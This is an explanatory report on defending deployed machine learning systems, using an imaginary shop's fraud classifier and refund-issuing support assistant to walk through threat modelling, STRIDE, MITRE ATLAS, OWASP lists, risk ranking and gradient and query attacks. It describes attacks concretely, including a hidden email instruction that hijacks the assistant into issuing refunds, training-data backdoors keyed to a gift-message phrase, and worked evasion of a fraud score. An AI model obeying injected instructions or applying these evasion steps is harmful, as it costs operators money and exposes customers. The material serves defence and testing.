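# Threat modelling, automated adversarial testing, containers and forensics as defences for deployed machine learning systems

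## The systems, the attacks and the four defences

A machine learning system is software that makes some of its decisions with a model, a mathematical function whose parameters a computer has fitted to examples. Companies use such systems to screen payments, filter email and read medical scans, and more recently to answer customers' questions and carry out tasks for them. People attack these systems, like other software, to steal money or information or to disable a service. Since about 2019, security engineers have urged companies that run machine learning systems to adopt four practices from ordinary software security. Threat modelling means writing down in advance who might attack a system and how. Automated adversarial testing uses a program to attack the system repeatedly, with its owner's permission. Containers and similar forms of isolation keep an intruder in one component from reaching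 the others, and forensics establishes afterwards what happened.

### The parts of a deployed system

An imaginary online shop uses two machine learning systems. Its fraud classifier scores each order using details such as the order's value, the age of the account and the delivery address, and the shop holds back any order that scores too high. Its support assistant, built on a language model, reads customers' emails, retrieves relevant help pages, writes replies and can issue refunds by calling the payment software. A language model that acts through tools in this way is called an agent.

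Each system is a chain of parts. The classifier's chain begins with data collection. The shop stores past orders and labels an order fraudulent if the cardholder later disputes the payment. Every month, the shop trains a model on these records and saves the fitted parameters in a model file. Serving software loads the file, feeds it inputs and returns its outputs. The application is the code around the serving software, such as the checkout code that compares a score with a threshold, or the program that combines an email, some help pages and the shop's standing instructions into one text for the assistant. The last part of the chain is the tools, which only the assistant has.

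The assistant's chain starts outside the shop, with a pre-trained language model that the shop's engineers downloaded from a public repository and fine-tuned (trained further) on old support emails. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that different organisations often handle the data, the training and the application, so a weakness in one widely used model can reach many products.

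The connections between components deserve as much attention as the model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which draws on full access to deployed systems with millions of users, reports that vulnerabilities often came from the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next received data outside the range it could handle, and making each model more accurate did not fix this. A shop that cleaned up delivery addresses with one model and passed the result to its fraud classifier would run the same risk.

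### Seven kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The changed input is an adversarial example. A thief with stolen card numbers, having noticed that the shop holds back large orders from new accounts, might split a purchase into small orders and place them from accounts opened months earlier. Much of the research concerns changes to images that are too small for a person to see, which an attacker calculates from the model's parameters. Real attackers may work more crudely. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had calculated nothing. (Attacks that fooled the detector with full confidence would not have turned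 up in that sample.)

Poisoning means adding or altering training data, or documents a model retrieves, to make the model misbehave. A fraud ring could place and pay for hundreds of cheap orders to one warehouse until the retrained classifier treats the address as safe. If the help pages carry customers' comments, a false comment about the refund policy can poison the assistant without any training. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which malicious records, at a rate of 8%, made a model that sets doses of the anticoagulant warfarin change the dose by 75% for half the patients. Documented cases outside the laboratory are fewer, because the attacker needs some influence over training. Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, along with Gmail's spam filter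 and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from new input after release, as the shop's classifier does.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A contractor who prepares the shop's training data could take every fraudulent order with a certain phrase in the gift message and label it honest. Anyone who knew the phrase could later use it to get a fraudulent order accepted. A normal accuracy test would miss this, since the model behaves properly on inputs without the trigger. Researchers have built a street-sign classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a particular sticker on it. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing the model's parameters directly, and some backdoors in pre-trained language models survive later fine-tuning.

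In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's function by querying it many times and fitting a second model to the answers. Siva Kumar and colleagues' 2019 catalogue describes an experiment in which researchers copied a credit-risk model on the commercial service BigML with 1,150 queries in ten minutes. The shop's classifier would take longer to copy, because each query requires an order and the checkout shows only whether the order went through. But an attacker with even a rough copy can test evasions on it without the shop seeing the failures.

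Attackers can also recover private training data. Model inversion reconstructs sensitive features, and membership inference determines whether a given person's record was in the training set. Researchers with access to a face recognition model and a person's name reconstructed the face well enough for online workers to pick the person from a line-up with 95% accuracy. The shop's assistant was trained on support emails, so it might repeat a customer's address to a stranger who prompts it skilfully.

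Prompt injection means placing instructions in content a language model reads so that it acts against its user or operator. An email to the shop might state, in white text on a white background, that a manager has approved a full refund. This works because the model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. The shop loses money if its assistant has a refund tool, whereas an assistant that could only write replies would send a bad reply. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw with the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. They add that no current mitigation offers full protection, and that designers may do better to assume that injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text.

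Attacks through malicious model files begin before the shop's model answers any emails. Some file formats can carry program code, which runs when the serving software loads the file. A file without such code may still hold a backdoored model. One check is to compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the hash its authors published. Researchers who looked at models for Caffe, an early deep learning toolkit, found one whose hash did not match and 22 with no published hash.

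Siva Kumar and colleagues judged that seven of the eleven attack classes in the 2019 catalogue break no ordinary rule about access. The attacker sends queries or data as a customer would, so passwords and permissions do not prevent the attack. Attackers still use conventional intrusion too. According to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), they combine these methods with phishing and lateral movement (moving from one compromised machine to the next).

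### Where the proposals came from

The four practices grew out of Microsoft's troubles with ordinary software. In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through the company's web server by exploiting an error in one line of code. The following January Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months while programmers and security experts worked together to fix known bugs. This led to the secure development lifecycle, a set of mandatory checks at each stage of building a product. Microsoft now divides it into requirements, design, implementation, verification and release, with training beforehand and incident response afterwards.

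The lifecycle looked successful enough to copy, and 122 organisations used it in some form by 2020. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), an interview study by Microsoft staff, gives a fall in reported vulnerabilities of 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and of 91% between SQL Server 2000 and SQL Server 2005. These before-and-after counts cannot separate the effect of the lifecycle from that of everything else that changed between versions.

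Microsoft had begun to extend the lifecycle to machine learning a year earlier. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told reviewers to assume that an attacker had already compromised the training data and its supplier, and the company had its engineers draw up a threat model before putting a machine learning system into production. The 2020 study examined other organisations' progress through interviews at 28 of them, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each, the interviewers spoke to a model developer and the person responsible for security. Most of the organisations worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, government and banking.

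Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 25 out of 28 without the right tools. The two figures agree only if the three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer are counted among those without protection. Five of the 28 had working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said of these attacks, "This looks futuristic", and was more worried about targeted phishing and malware.

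Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most. The table shows their answers alongside the 2019 judgement on access.

| Attack | Organisations naming it the worst | Breaks ordinary access rules |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 | No |
| Model extraction | 6 | No |
| Model inversion | 4 | No |
| Backdoor | 4 | Yes |
| Membership inference | 3 | No |
| Evasion | 2 | No |
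| Evasion with physical objects | 0 | No |
| Reprogramming a model for another task | 0 | No |
| Model provider recovering a customer's training data | 0 | Yes |
| Attack on the machine learning supply chain | 0 | Yes |
| Exploiting software dependencies | 0 | Yes |

The answers add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations had only one choice (the paper's count of organisations by sector also adds up to 29). Poisoning may have led because people remembered Tay, as the paper suggests. It is harder to explain why no organisation chose the supply chain, since 26 of the 28 built their models with other people's toolkits or rented them as a service. Many security analysts assumed that a toolkit from a large company had already been tested against attacks. With only one choice each, organisations may also have worried about suppliers without putting them first. The sample left out startups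 and leaned towards security-minded organisations in the United States and Europe. Later surveys are a better guide to present practice.

The study lists twelve gaps between the lifecycle and what machine learning needs, and threat modelling is not among them. According to its one sentence on threat modelling, developers use the method to judge the impact of an attack, while red teaming helps to show the likelihood. Red teaming is an attack by an independent team with the owner's permission. Strictly, it shows how easily an attack succeeds, but not how often anyone will try it.

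Siva Kumar and colleagues were more definite about automated testing. They wanted programs that attack models to run in the release pipeline software teams already used, so that engineers would not have to learn a separate routine. This pipeline builds and tests each piece of submitted code and moves it towards the customer, with security tools at every step. Toolkits such as CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox could already do some of this testing in 2020, but extending it to model extraction and the recovery of training data was still a research problem.

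The idea of using containers came from a question about incident response. A responder who confirms an attack must establish its blast radius, which is everything the attacker can reach after compromising one component, and then cut that component off. With ransomware, this means finding the machines connected to the infected one and taking the affected machines off the network. Companies tie machine learning systems so tightly into their operations that a failure in one can upset others, so the question was whether these systems could be "containerized" to quarantine the healthy ones from a compromised one. The word here meant isolation in general. To an engineer, a container is a group of processes that has a restricted view of a machine and shares its operating system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware.

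The discussion of forensics raised several open questions. Should an investigator collect the model file, the queries, the training data, the logs, or all of them? How could the investigator collect them if an outside provider runs the model? Could provenance, a record of where data and models came from and how they changed, help find the cause? The one piece of practical advice for system builders was to carry out the attacks their organisation fears and check that each leaves a recognisable trace in the logs.

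One part of the programme, a public catalogue of attacks on models like the one that the non-profit MITRE keeps for conventional hacking, soon followed. Microsoft presented a first version, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, in October 2020, and it had grown into MITRE ATLAS by the time of Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021). Prompt injection, which is missing from the eleven classes of 2019, has since forced a wider revision. Microsoft (2026) has extended its lifecycle to cover threat modelling for AI, the identity and permissions of agents, and mechanisms for shutting a system down. The company's reason is that prompts, plugins, retrieved data and stored memory all let unsafe input into a system that no longer has clear trust boundaries. These are the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. Microsoft's announcement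 includes no measurements of the results.

The four practices address the email with the hidden refund instruction in different ways. Threat modelling is meant to anticipate the attack before launch, when someone at the shop notes that customers' emails cross a trust boundary and that the assistant receiving them can spend money. Automated testing checks whether the trick works by sending the assistant thousands of such emails and counting the refunds. Isolation can limit the damage by keeping a hijacked assistant away from the customer database and the fraud classifier, though it cannot stop the assistant from misusing a refund tool that the shop has given it. Forensics is used to trace an unexplained refund back to the email that caused it, which requires the shop to have kept the email and a record of what the assistant did.

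## Threat modelling: listing and ranking attacks in advance

A threat model is a statement of what an organisation wants to protect, from whom, and what the attacker can know, reach and do. For the shop's support assistant, it might start by listing the shop's money and its customers' addresses as things to protect, and anyone who can send an email as a possible attacker. To fill in the rest, engineers draw the system, look for possible attacks at each point in the drawing, rank them and choose a control for each. They can do this before writing any code, while the design is still easy to change.

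### From a diagram to a description of the attacker

The drawing shows how data flows through the system. For the assistant, data flows from the customer's email, the help pages and the customer's order record, through the application and the language model, to a reply or a refund command for the payment software. The drawing should also include the model file from the public repository and the old support emails used for fine-tuning, which are easy to forget because they entered the system before launch.

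Next the engineers mark the trust boundaries. The customer's email crosses one when it enters the application, and so do the help pages, because customers can comment on them. The model file crossed one when the shop downloaded it. Another boundary lies between the language model and the payment software. A stranger's email may have shaped the model's output, so the payment software should check a refund command from the model as carefully as one from the internet.

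The engineers then describe the attacker. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) follows the usual practice in machine learning research and describes the attacker by goal, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to ruin a model's performance in general (availability), to cause particular errors while everything else works normally (integrity), or to obtain the model or its training data (confidentiality). A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, a black-box attacker sees only its answers, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. Capabilities are the things the attacker can change, such as training records, labels or inputs.

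A plausible attacker for the assistant is a customer who wants a refund on goods they mean to keep. They have read the refund policy, can send any number of emails and can comment on help pages, but cannot reach the payment software directly. They may know which public model the shop built the assistant from, if one of the shop's engineers has mentioned it in a talk or a job advertisement.

### STRIDE and learned components

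Many engineers list the threats at each boundary using STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote at Microsoft in 1999. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat.

| Threat | What it violates | Example at the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A thief writes from an address that looks like another customer's |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder edits the refund policy on a help page |
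| Repudiation | Accountability | A customer denies having asked for a refund, and the shop has not kept the email |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A reply contains another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Availability | Thousands of long emails use up the computing budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | The sender of an email gets the assistant to do something only staff may do |

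An analyst considers which of the six types of threat could occur at each part of the drawing. Some analysts prefer to examine each pair of communicating parts, since many attacks happen in the exchange between them.

STRIDE suits software that behaves as its programmers specified unless somebody interferes with it. A learned model has no such specification. A thief who splits a large purchase into small orders to get past a shop's fraud classifier doesn't impersonate anyone at the software level or alter stored data, and the classifier computes exactly the function that the shop fitted. Model extraction does disclose information, but through answers that the system is meant to give. Microsoft's 2019 catalogue showed that most attacks on models break no access rule, so an analyst who looks only for broken rules will miss them.

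The checklist therefore needs more questions. Who can influence the training data through ordinary use of the product? What could someone learn about the model, or about the people in its training data, from thousands of answers? Which errors does the model already make, and could a customer find them? For a language model, the analyst also has to ask whose text ends up in the same stream as the operator's instructions. Prompt injection fits under elevation of privilege, because a sentence in a stranger's email gains the authority of the shop's own instructions. An analyst used to conventional software might have marked the email as data on the drawing and missed this attack.

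Even on ordinary software, people who use STRIDE miss many threats. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), 57 master's students used it to analyse a system. They reported few false threats but overlooked a large share of the real ones. Professionals may do better, but the threats listed in a threat model are probably real and others are probably missing.

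### The catalogues

Public catalogues of attacks help to lengthen the list. MITRE ATLAS, which grew out of Microsoft's 2020 matrix, is a table of attackers' tactics and techniques. Each column is a tactic, meaning the attacker's purpose at some stage, and lists techniques for achieving it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the July release of the underlying data, has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional hacking. The other two are gaining access to a model and staging an attack on it, for example by training a copy to practise on.

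The catalogue is growing quickly. It had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques by August 2026, according to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026). Many of the additions concern agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes a release every month and has begun to issue rapid reports on major incidents.

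Since September 2025, each technique has also carried a maturity rating. A technique is "feasible" if researchers have made it work, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The ratings help an analyst put likely attacks first, but they measure documented evidence, not difficulty. For example, MITRE rates reading a target's technical blog as only "feasible", although it requires nothing more than a web browser.

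The shop's analyst could filter ATLAS for techniques that apply to agents and work through the tactics in the order an attacker would. During reconnaissance, the attacker finds out which model the shop uses. During resource development, they download the same public model, and during attack staging, they test emails on their own copy until one works. They then send that email to the shop, and the impact is the refund. The email is the only step the shop can see, and MITRE notes that defenders can do little about staging that happens offline.

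MITRE (2026) used the catalogue in a similar way to study OpenClaw, an open-source agent that completes tasks without continuous human supervision. Its analysts matched attacks on the agent to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed the order of the steps, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. A control at a chokepoint can block several attacks.

An analyst still needs the general catalogue for the conventional intrusions that accompany attacks on models. The boundary between the two is blurring. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes a new version of ATT&CK, released in October 2026, with techniques that target or use AI. One of its new entries is an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

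The NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2, is more useful for naming an attack and finding out what is known about stopping it. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models such as the fraud classifier, the 2025 edition covers evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy. For generative models it adds supply-chain attacks, prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents, and it gives mitigations for each class and their limitations. The 2025 edition is the latest final version, but Vassilev and colleagues released a draft successor, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026, for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, and the draft has a separate index for them.

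The shortest catalogues come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer organisation best known for its list of web application flaws. OWASP (2026) published its current list for language model applications in August, with attack scenarios, mitigations and references to the NIST and MITRE catalogues. SC Media reports that prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than its task requires. The other seven entries are supply-chain risks, poisoning, unbounded consumption of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context (such as the operator's instructions), weaknesses in retrieval databases, and improper handling of outputs.

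OWASP first published a separate list for agents in December 2025. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes it as a companion to the LLM list. The agent list includes hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools and abusing its identity and permissions. Both lists apply to the shop's assistant because it writes text and spends money.

OWASP's ranking rests mainly on a vote among its community. For the 2026 edition, its volunteers also analysed 7,714 security incidents, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the results did not always match the vote. Some disagreement is to be expected, because incident records contain only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, while votes may follow the news. Neither is a good guide to a particular organisation's risks, so an analyst does better to use the list to check for omissions than to copy its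 order.

All these catalogues are written for readers who know something about attacks on models. Appel (2025) reviewed the literature in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* and found that the MITRE and NIST frameworks require training that practitioners often lack. She cites interviews in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers named. A team with so little knowledge of attacks could copy ten headings from OWASP into a document without knowing which applied to its product.

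### Ranking the support assistant's threats

Once the shop has its list, it has to decide what to fix first. A common method is to calculate each attack's expected yearly cost by multiplying the number of times it is likely to succeed in a year by the cost of each success. The table shows this calculation for six threats to the support assistant, using invented figures.

| Threat | Successes a year | Cost of each | Yearly cost | Yearly cost without refund tool | Control |
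|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in an email triggers a refund | 120 | $80 | $9,600 | $600 | Payment software checks each refund against the record of returned goods |
| Malicious model file runs code on the server | 0.02 | $250,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | Check the file's hash and load it in isolation |
| Stranger obtains another customer's address | 3 | $1,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 | Supply only the sender's own order record; remove addresses from training emails |
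| False comment on a help page misstates the refund policy | 2 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $800 | Keep customers' comments out of the retrieved text |
| Flood of long emails runs up the computing bill | 4 | $500 | $2,000 | $2,000 | Limit the number and length of emails per sender |
| Backdoor in the downloaded model issues refunds | 0.01 | $60,000 | $600 | $100 | Cap total refunds per day |

With the refund tool in place, hidden instructions in emails are the most expensive threat, and the six threats together cost $25,700 a year. If the shop removes the tool and has its staff issue refunds, the emails still fool the model 120 times, but each time the model only writes a reply promising money, which a member of staff has to correct at a cost of about $5. This threat drops from first place to fifth. The false comment and the backdoor also cost less. The malicious file moves up to first place, although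 it is no more likely than before, and the total falls to $13,000.

Removing the tool also costs money. If the assistant issues 6,000 legitimate refunds a year and each would take $1.50 of staff time, the shop spends $9,000 to save $12,700. It might prefer to keep the tool and add the check against returned goods. If the check stops nine in ten of the false refunds that emails trigger, their yearly cost falls to $960, and honest customers still get their money at once. The check is ordinary code outside the model, so the wording of an email cannot change its result.

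The least reliable figures in such a table are those for rare events. The shop can estimate the number of false refunds from its own accounts, but it has no records to support an estimate that a malicious file will strike once in fifty years. If the true rate were once in ten years, the yearly cost would be $25,000, far more than for any other threat. Researchers who measure attacks statistically have to state the same kind of assumption explicitly, as a probability distribution over the attacks they expect. An average can also mislead a small company, because a single loss of $250,000 might close the shop. That risk is reason enough to check the file's hash, wherever the threat ranks.

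The table goes out of date whenever the system changes. If the shop later lets the assistant change delivery addresses, a hijacked assistant could redirect parcels, and a threat that was not on the list may become the worst one. New attacks also appear while the system stays the same. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems and supports continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI systems. In practice, the shop should revisit the drawing before each new tool, data source or model goes live, and at fixed intervals in between.

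### Attackers in research and in practice

Much of what analysts know about attacks on models comes from academic papers, so it matters whether the attackers in those papers resemble real ones. Grosse and colleagues compared the assumptions behind six kinds of attack with conditions that 271 people working with machine learning reported in an anonymous 2023 survey. The questions covered whether outsiders could access the training data and the model's parameters, inputs and outputs, and how many queries outsiders could make.

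The most common arrangement, which 32.8% of respondents reported, let outsiders send queries and see the answers but nothing else. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access at all. Only 4.1% let outsiders both submit inputs and see the model's parameters, as white-box evasion requires, whereas 34.6% had systems open to black-box evasion.

Research on poisoning has assumed that attackers have too much influence over the training data. In 13 of 16 papers in an earlier review, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the data, and in the other three more than 30%. Only 6.6% of respondents had training data that outsiders could reach directly. An attacker can also poison public sources, such as web pages that a company later collects, but 30.3% of respondents used no public data and for 20.4% it made up less than a tenth of their data. Even where a company uses a lot of public data, an attacker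 is unlikely to control all of it. Third-party models may be an easier way in, since 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned them.

Query limits showed a similar mismatch. The attacks in eight of eleven papers on black-box evasion needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. Most systems allowed fewer than 100 queries or none at all, while about 16% set no limit. The actual mismatch is smaller, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. By the paper's count, about 29% of the systems allowed at least 100.

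Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six attacks are possible in practice, but that research often assumes too much in the attacker's favour. Their survey supports this for the systems it covered. They recruited participants, mostly from Europe and North America, through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and a quarter left some questions unanswered. They also excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about assistants like the shop's. Anyone can query that assistant by email as often as they like, and the shop reads the assistant's replies to strangers only if something goes wrong.

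Respondents who knew more about AI security did not report tighter access to models than the rest. Perhaps access depends on the product, since a company that sells predictions has to accept queries whatever its engineers know about attacks. An analyst should therefore base the access shown in the drawing on the running system, not on what a careful team would have allowed.

### Managing risk without a robust model

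A robust model is one that an attacker cannot reliably push into errors by changing its inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should spend their money on something other than robust models. Robust models are less accurate on ordinary inputs because they ignore weak correlations that usually help but that an attacker could exploit. They can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train.

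The argument starts from a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the company gives up for robustness. Assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets ordinary inputs wrong. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing, the two models are equally good when

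z = A × p.

Suppose the shop's fraud classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of orders are attacks. A robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which means staying above 94.05%. Even this small margin is generous, because real robust models resist attacks much less well than assumed here.

The result changes if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error. When it costs r times as much, the same equations give

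z = r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p).

At r = 10, the shop could accept an 8.7-point drop in accuracy, to 86.3%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude. They give the example of a loan, which a company can often recover from an honest borrower but not from a thief who has moved the money abroad. The formula therefore favours ordinary models only if attacks are rare or their costs are modest.

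The extra cost of training the robust model also has to be less than the value of the errors it prevents. With equal error costs, the model prevents A × p − z errors per order on average. If it lost half a percentage point of accuracy, it would save the shop 450 errors on every 100,000 orders, worth $9,000 at $20 an error. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training an ordinary model at between $40 and $100,000. A hundredfold increase would be unaffordable at the top of that range, but at the bottom it would bring the cost to $4,000. A fraud classifier that uses a few dozen details of an order is closer to the bottom.

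Raff and colleagues judge where attacks are likely by combining three kinds of attack with three levels of attacker knowledge. They call black-box and grey-box evasion realistic. At the same levels, they call model extraction and the recovery of training data "solvable", partly through differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated randomness so that answers reveal little about any one person. They regard poisoning as unrealistic in most cases and all white-box attacks as impractical, arguing that an intruder with that much access has easier ways to do harm. For example, someone who could alter a medical scan unnoticed could alter the patient's record instead.

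These ratings are the paper's own judgements, and the one for poisoning is hard to accept for systems that learn from their users. The attacks on Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal happened outside the laboratory. The paper leaves out Microsoft's Tay because the people who corrupted it used no algorithm, but a company that loses its chatbot suffers the same loss whether or not the attackers used one.

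The eight case studies are better evidence. Most come from ATLAS, and in six of them Raff and colleagues found that the victim could have managed the risk without a robust model, or that there was little risk to manage. The most costly case was a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that used facial recognition to approve invoices. The attackers took photographs of other people, animated them with deepfake software and obtained $77 million. MITRE (2023) cites this case to show that attacks on AI cause real losses, but Raff and colleagues conclude from it that the office should have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key. The attackers would then have gained nothing by fooling the face recogniser. However, nobody has tested these remedies on the systems concerned, and missing controls are easier to identify after an attack.

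Some of the recommended measures would help the shop more than others. Putting a barrier in front of the model, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, deters people who want to copy a translation service, but not thieves who already hold stolen cards. Frequent retraining can stop an evasion from working before the attacker has profited from it. The shop already retrains every month, but this is also how a fraud ring's cheap orders get into the model. A digital signature on each training record would reveal later tampering, but the ring's orders are genuine when they arrive and would receive valid signatures. Signatures would mainly help the shop return to a version of the data from before the attack.

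Random auditing looks more promising. If staff investigate 300 orders chosen at random and find no attacks, the shop can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of orders, provided the staff would recognise an attack. This supplies p for the formula. The shop has to repeat the audit because p depends on the defence. Once thieves discover that small orders from old accounts go through, they will place more of them, and last month's audit will underestimate p.

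Raff and colleagues still recommend robustness for governments, for banks and other valuable targets, and for companies whose models go into other companies' products. They expect more organisations to need it as easier attacks disappear. Their general advice to look first at the system around the model holds up well, and it applies even more strongly to language models. No one can yet sell the shop a model that reliably ignores hidden instructions, but the shop can decide what a misled assistant is able to do.

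### When the attacker is stronger than expected

A threat model helps prevent attacks only if someone builds the controls it calls for. The table above won't help the shop until someone writes the check on refunds, and it does harm if managers take the finished document as proof that the work is done. Each control needs an owner and a test that shows it works.

The more serious failure is to underestimate the attacker. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks with full knowledge of a model always succeeded, while attacks with realistic, partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. A defender who counts on the lower figure is relying on secrecy, which can be lost in a day. One facial recognition company left its training data and code open to anyone through a badly configured web service, so attackers could have gone from black-box to white-box without touching the model.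 The makers of the antivirus program Cylance couldn't rely on secrecy because they sold copies to the public. Researchers took the program apart, found strings of text that its detector treated as signs of harmless software, and added them to malicious files, which it then let through. This is one of the cases in which Raff and colleagues see little alternative to a more robust model.

Attackers can also be more capable than the defender expected. OpenAI, for example, underestimated its own agents in the case of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a public repository of models. A threat model that assumes a bored customer with a few free evenings will underestimate the threat if that customer has an agent that can try ten thousand emails overnight.

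As a precaution, the shop can go through the table again, dropping one assumption at a time. If the thief has the shop's fine-tuned model file and can work out an email that triggers a refund every time, the 120 successes a year might become 5,000, at a cost of $400,000. Prompts that tell the model to be careful would then be worthless, as would keeping the shop's instructions secret. The check against returned goods would still work, because it doesn't depend on what the thief knows about the model.

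## Automated attacks on classifiers and other predictive models

A threat model depends partly on guesses about how often an attack would succeed. For attacks that change a model's input, the shop can replace some of these guesses with measurements. It takes fraudulent orders that its classifier holds back and runs a program to search for small changes that would get them accepted.

### Searching for an input that changes the answer

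*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) states the search for adversarial examples as an optimisation problem. Suppose a model g correctly puts an input x in class c. The attack program looks for an input z, within distance ε of x, that makes the loss L(g(z), c) as large as possible. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from c. If the model puts z in another class, z is an adversarial example.

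A program that can read the model's parameters can calculate the gradient ∇L, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases. Projected gradient descent, the most popular attack of this kind, repeats the step

x_new = P(x_old + η × sign(∇L(x_old))).

This moves every feature by the step size η in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection P then pulls back any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value.

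One step is enough to evade a linear model. Suppose the fraud score has weights of 2 for the order's value, −1 for the account's age and 0.5 for the delivery distance, with each feature measured in standard deviations, and the shop holds back any order that scores above zero. A thief's order scores 0.3. The program lowers the score by reducing the value, raising the age and shortening the distance, each by ε. The score falls by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε, so it drops below zero once ε exceeds 0.3/3.5, or about 0.086. If one standard deviation of order value is $100, the thief needs to spend only about $8.60 less, provided the account is also slightly older and the address slightly nearer.

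A neural network's gradient differs from point to point, so the program takes many small steps, and poorly chosen settings can make a weak model look strong. Croce and Hein showed this on a network so confident in its answers that the gradient rounded to zero almost everywhere, leaving the attack no direction to follow. When they divided the network's raw outputs by a constant, its decisions did not change, but the same attack succeeded much more often.

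Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that halve the step size when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far. One of these two uses a loss that does not change when the model's outputs are rescaled. FAB looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer, and Square Attack is a random search that uses only the model's output scores. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases the models were less accurate under attack than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the gap was more than 10%.

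AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), but passing it is only a minimum requirement for a defence. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Talluri also found that leading image models' average robustness across several kinds of change to the image was 23.5 percentage points higher than their robustness to the worst kind, which is the only kind an attacker needs.

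### Attacks that only send queries

Many fraud classifiers are collections of decision trees. Their scores change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient, and a thief could not read the parameters anyway. Query attacks need only the model's outputs, and one of them, HopSkipJump, needs only the final decision. Against the shop, it would start from an order that the classifier accepts and move it step by step towards the order the thief wants to place, using further queries to stay just on the accepted side of the boundary.

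The result of an adversarial test depends heavily on the choice of attack. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 records to attack a tree-based network intrusion detector. One attack, which estimates the gradient from small changes to the input, found no adversarial examples, probably because small changes rarely alter a tree's score. Another, designed for tabular data, cut the detector's accuracy from 99.3% to 11.3% in a fifth of a second.

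### Changes a fraudster can make

A single limit ε treats all features alike, but a thief who can take $9 off an order cannot quickly make the account older. If the account's age is fixed, the thief needs an ε of 0.3/2.5 = 0.12 for the order in the example, or $12 off the order. If the goods must also go to a particular address, only the value can change, and the required ε rises to 0.15.
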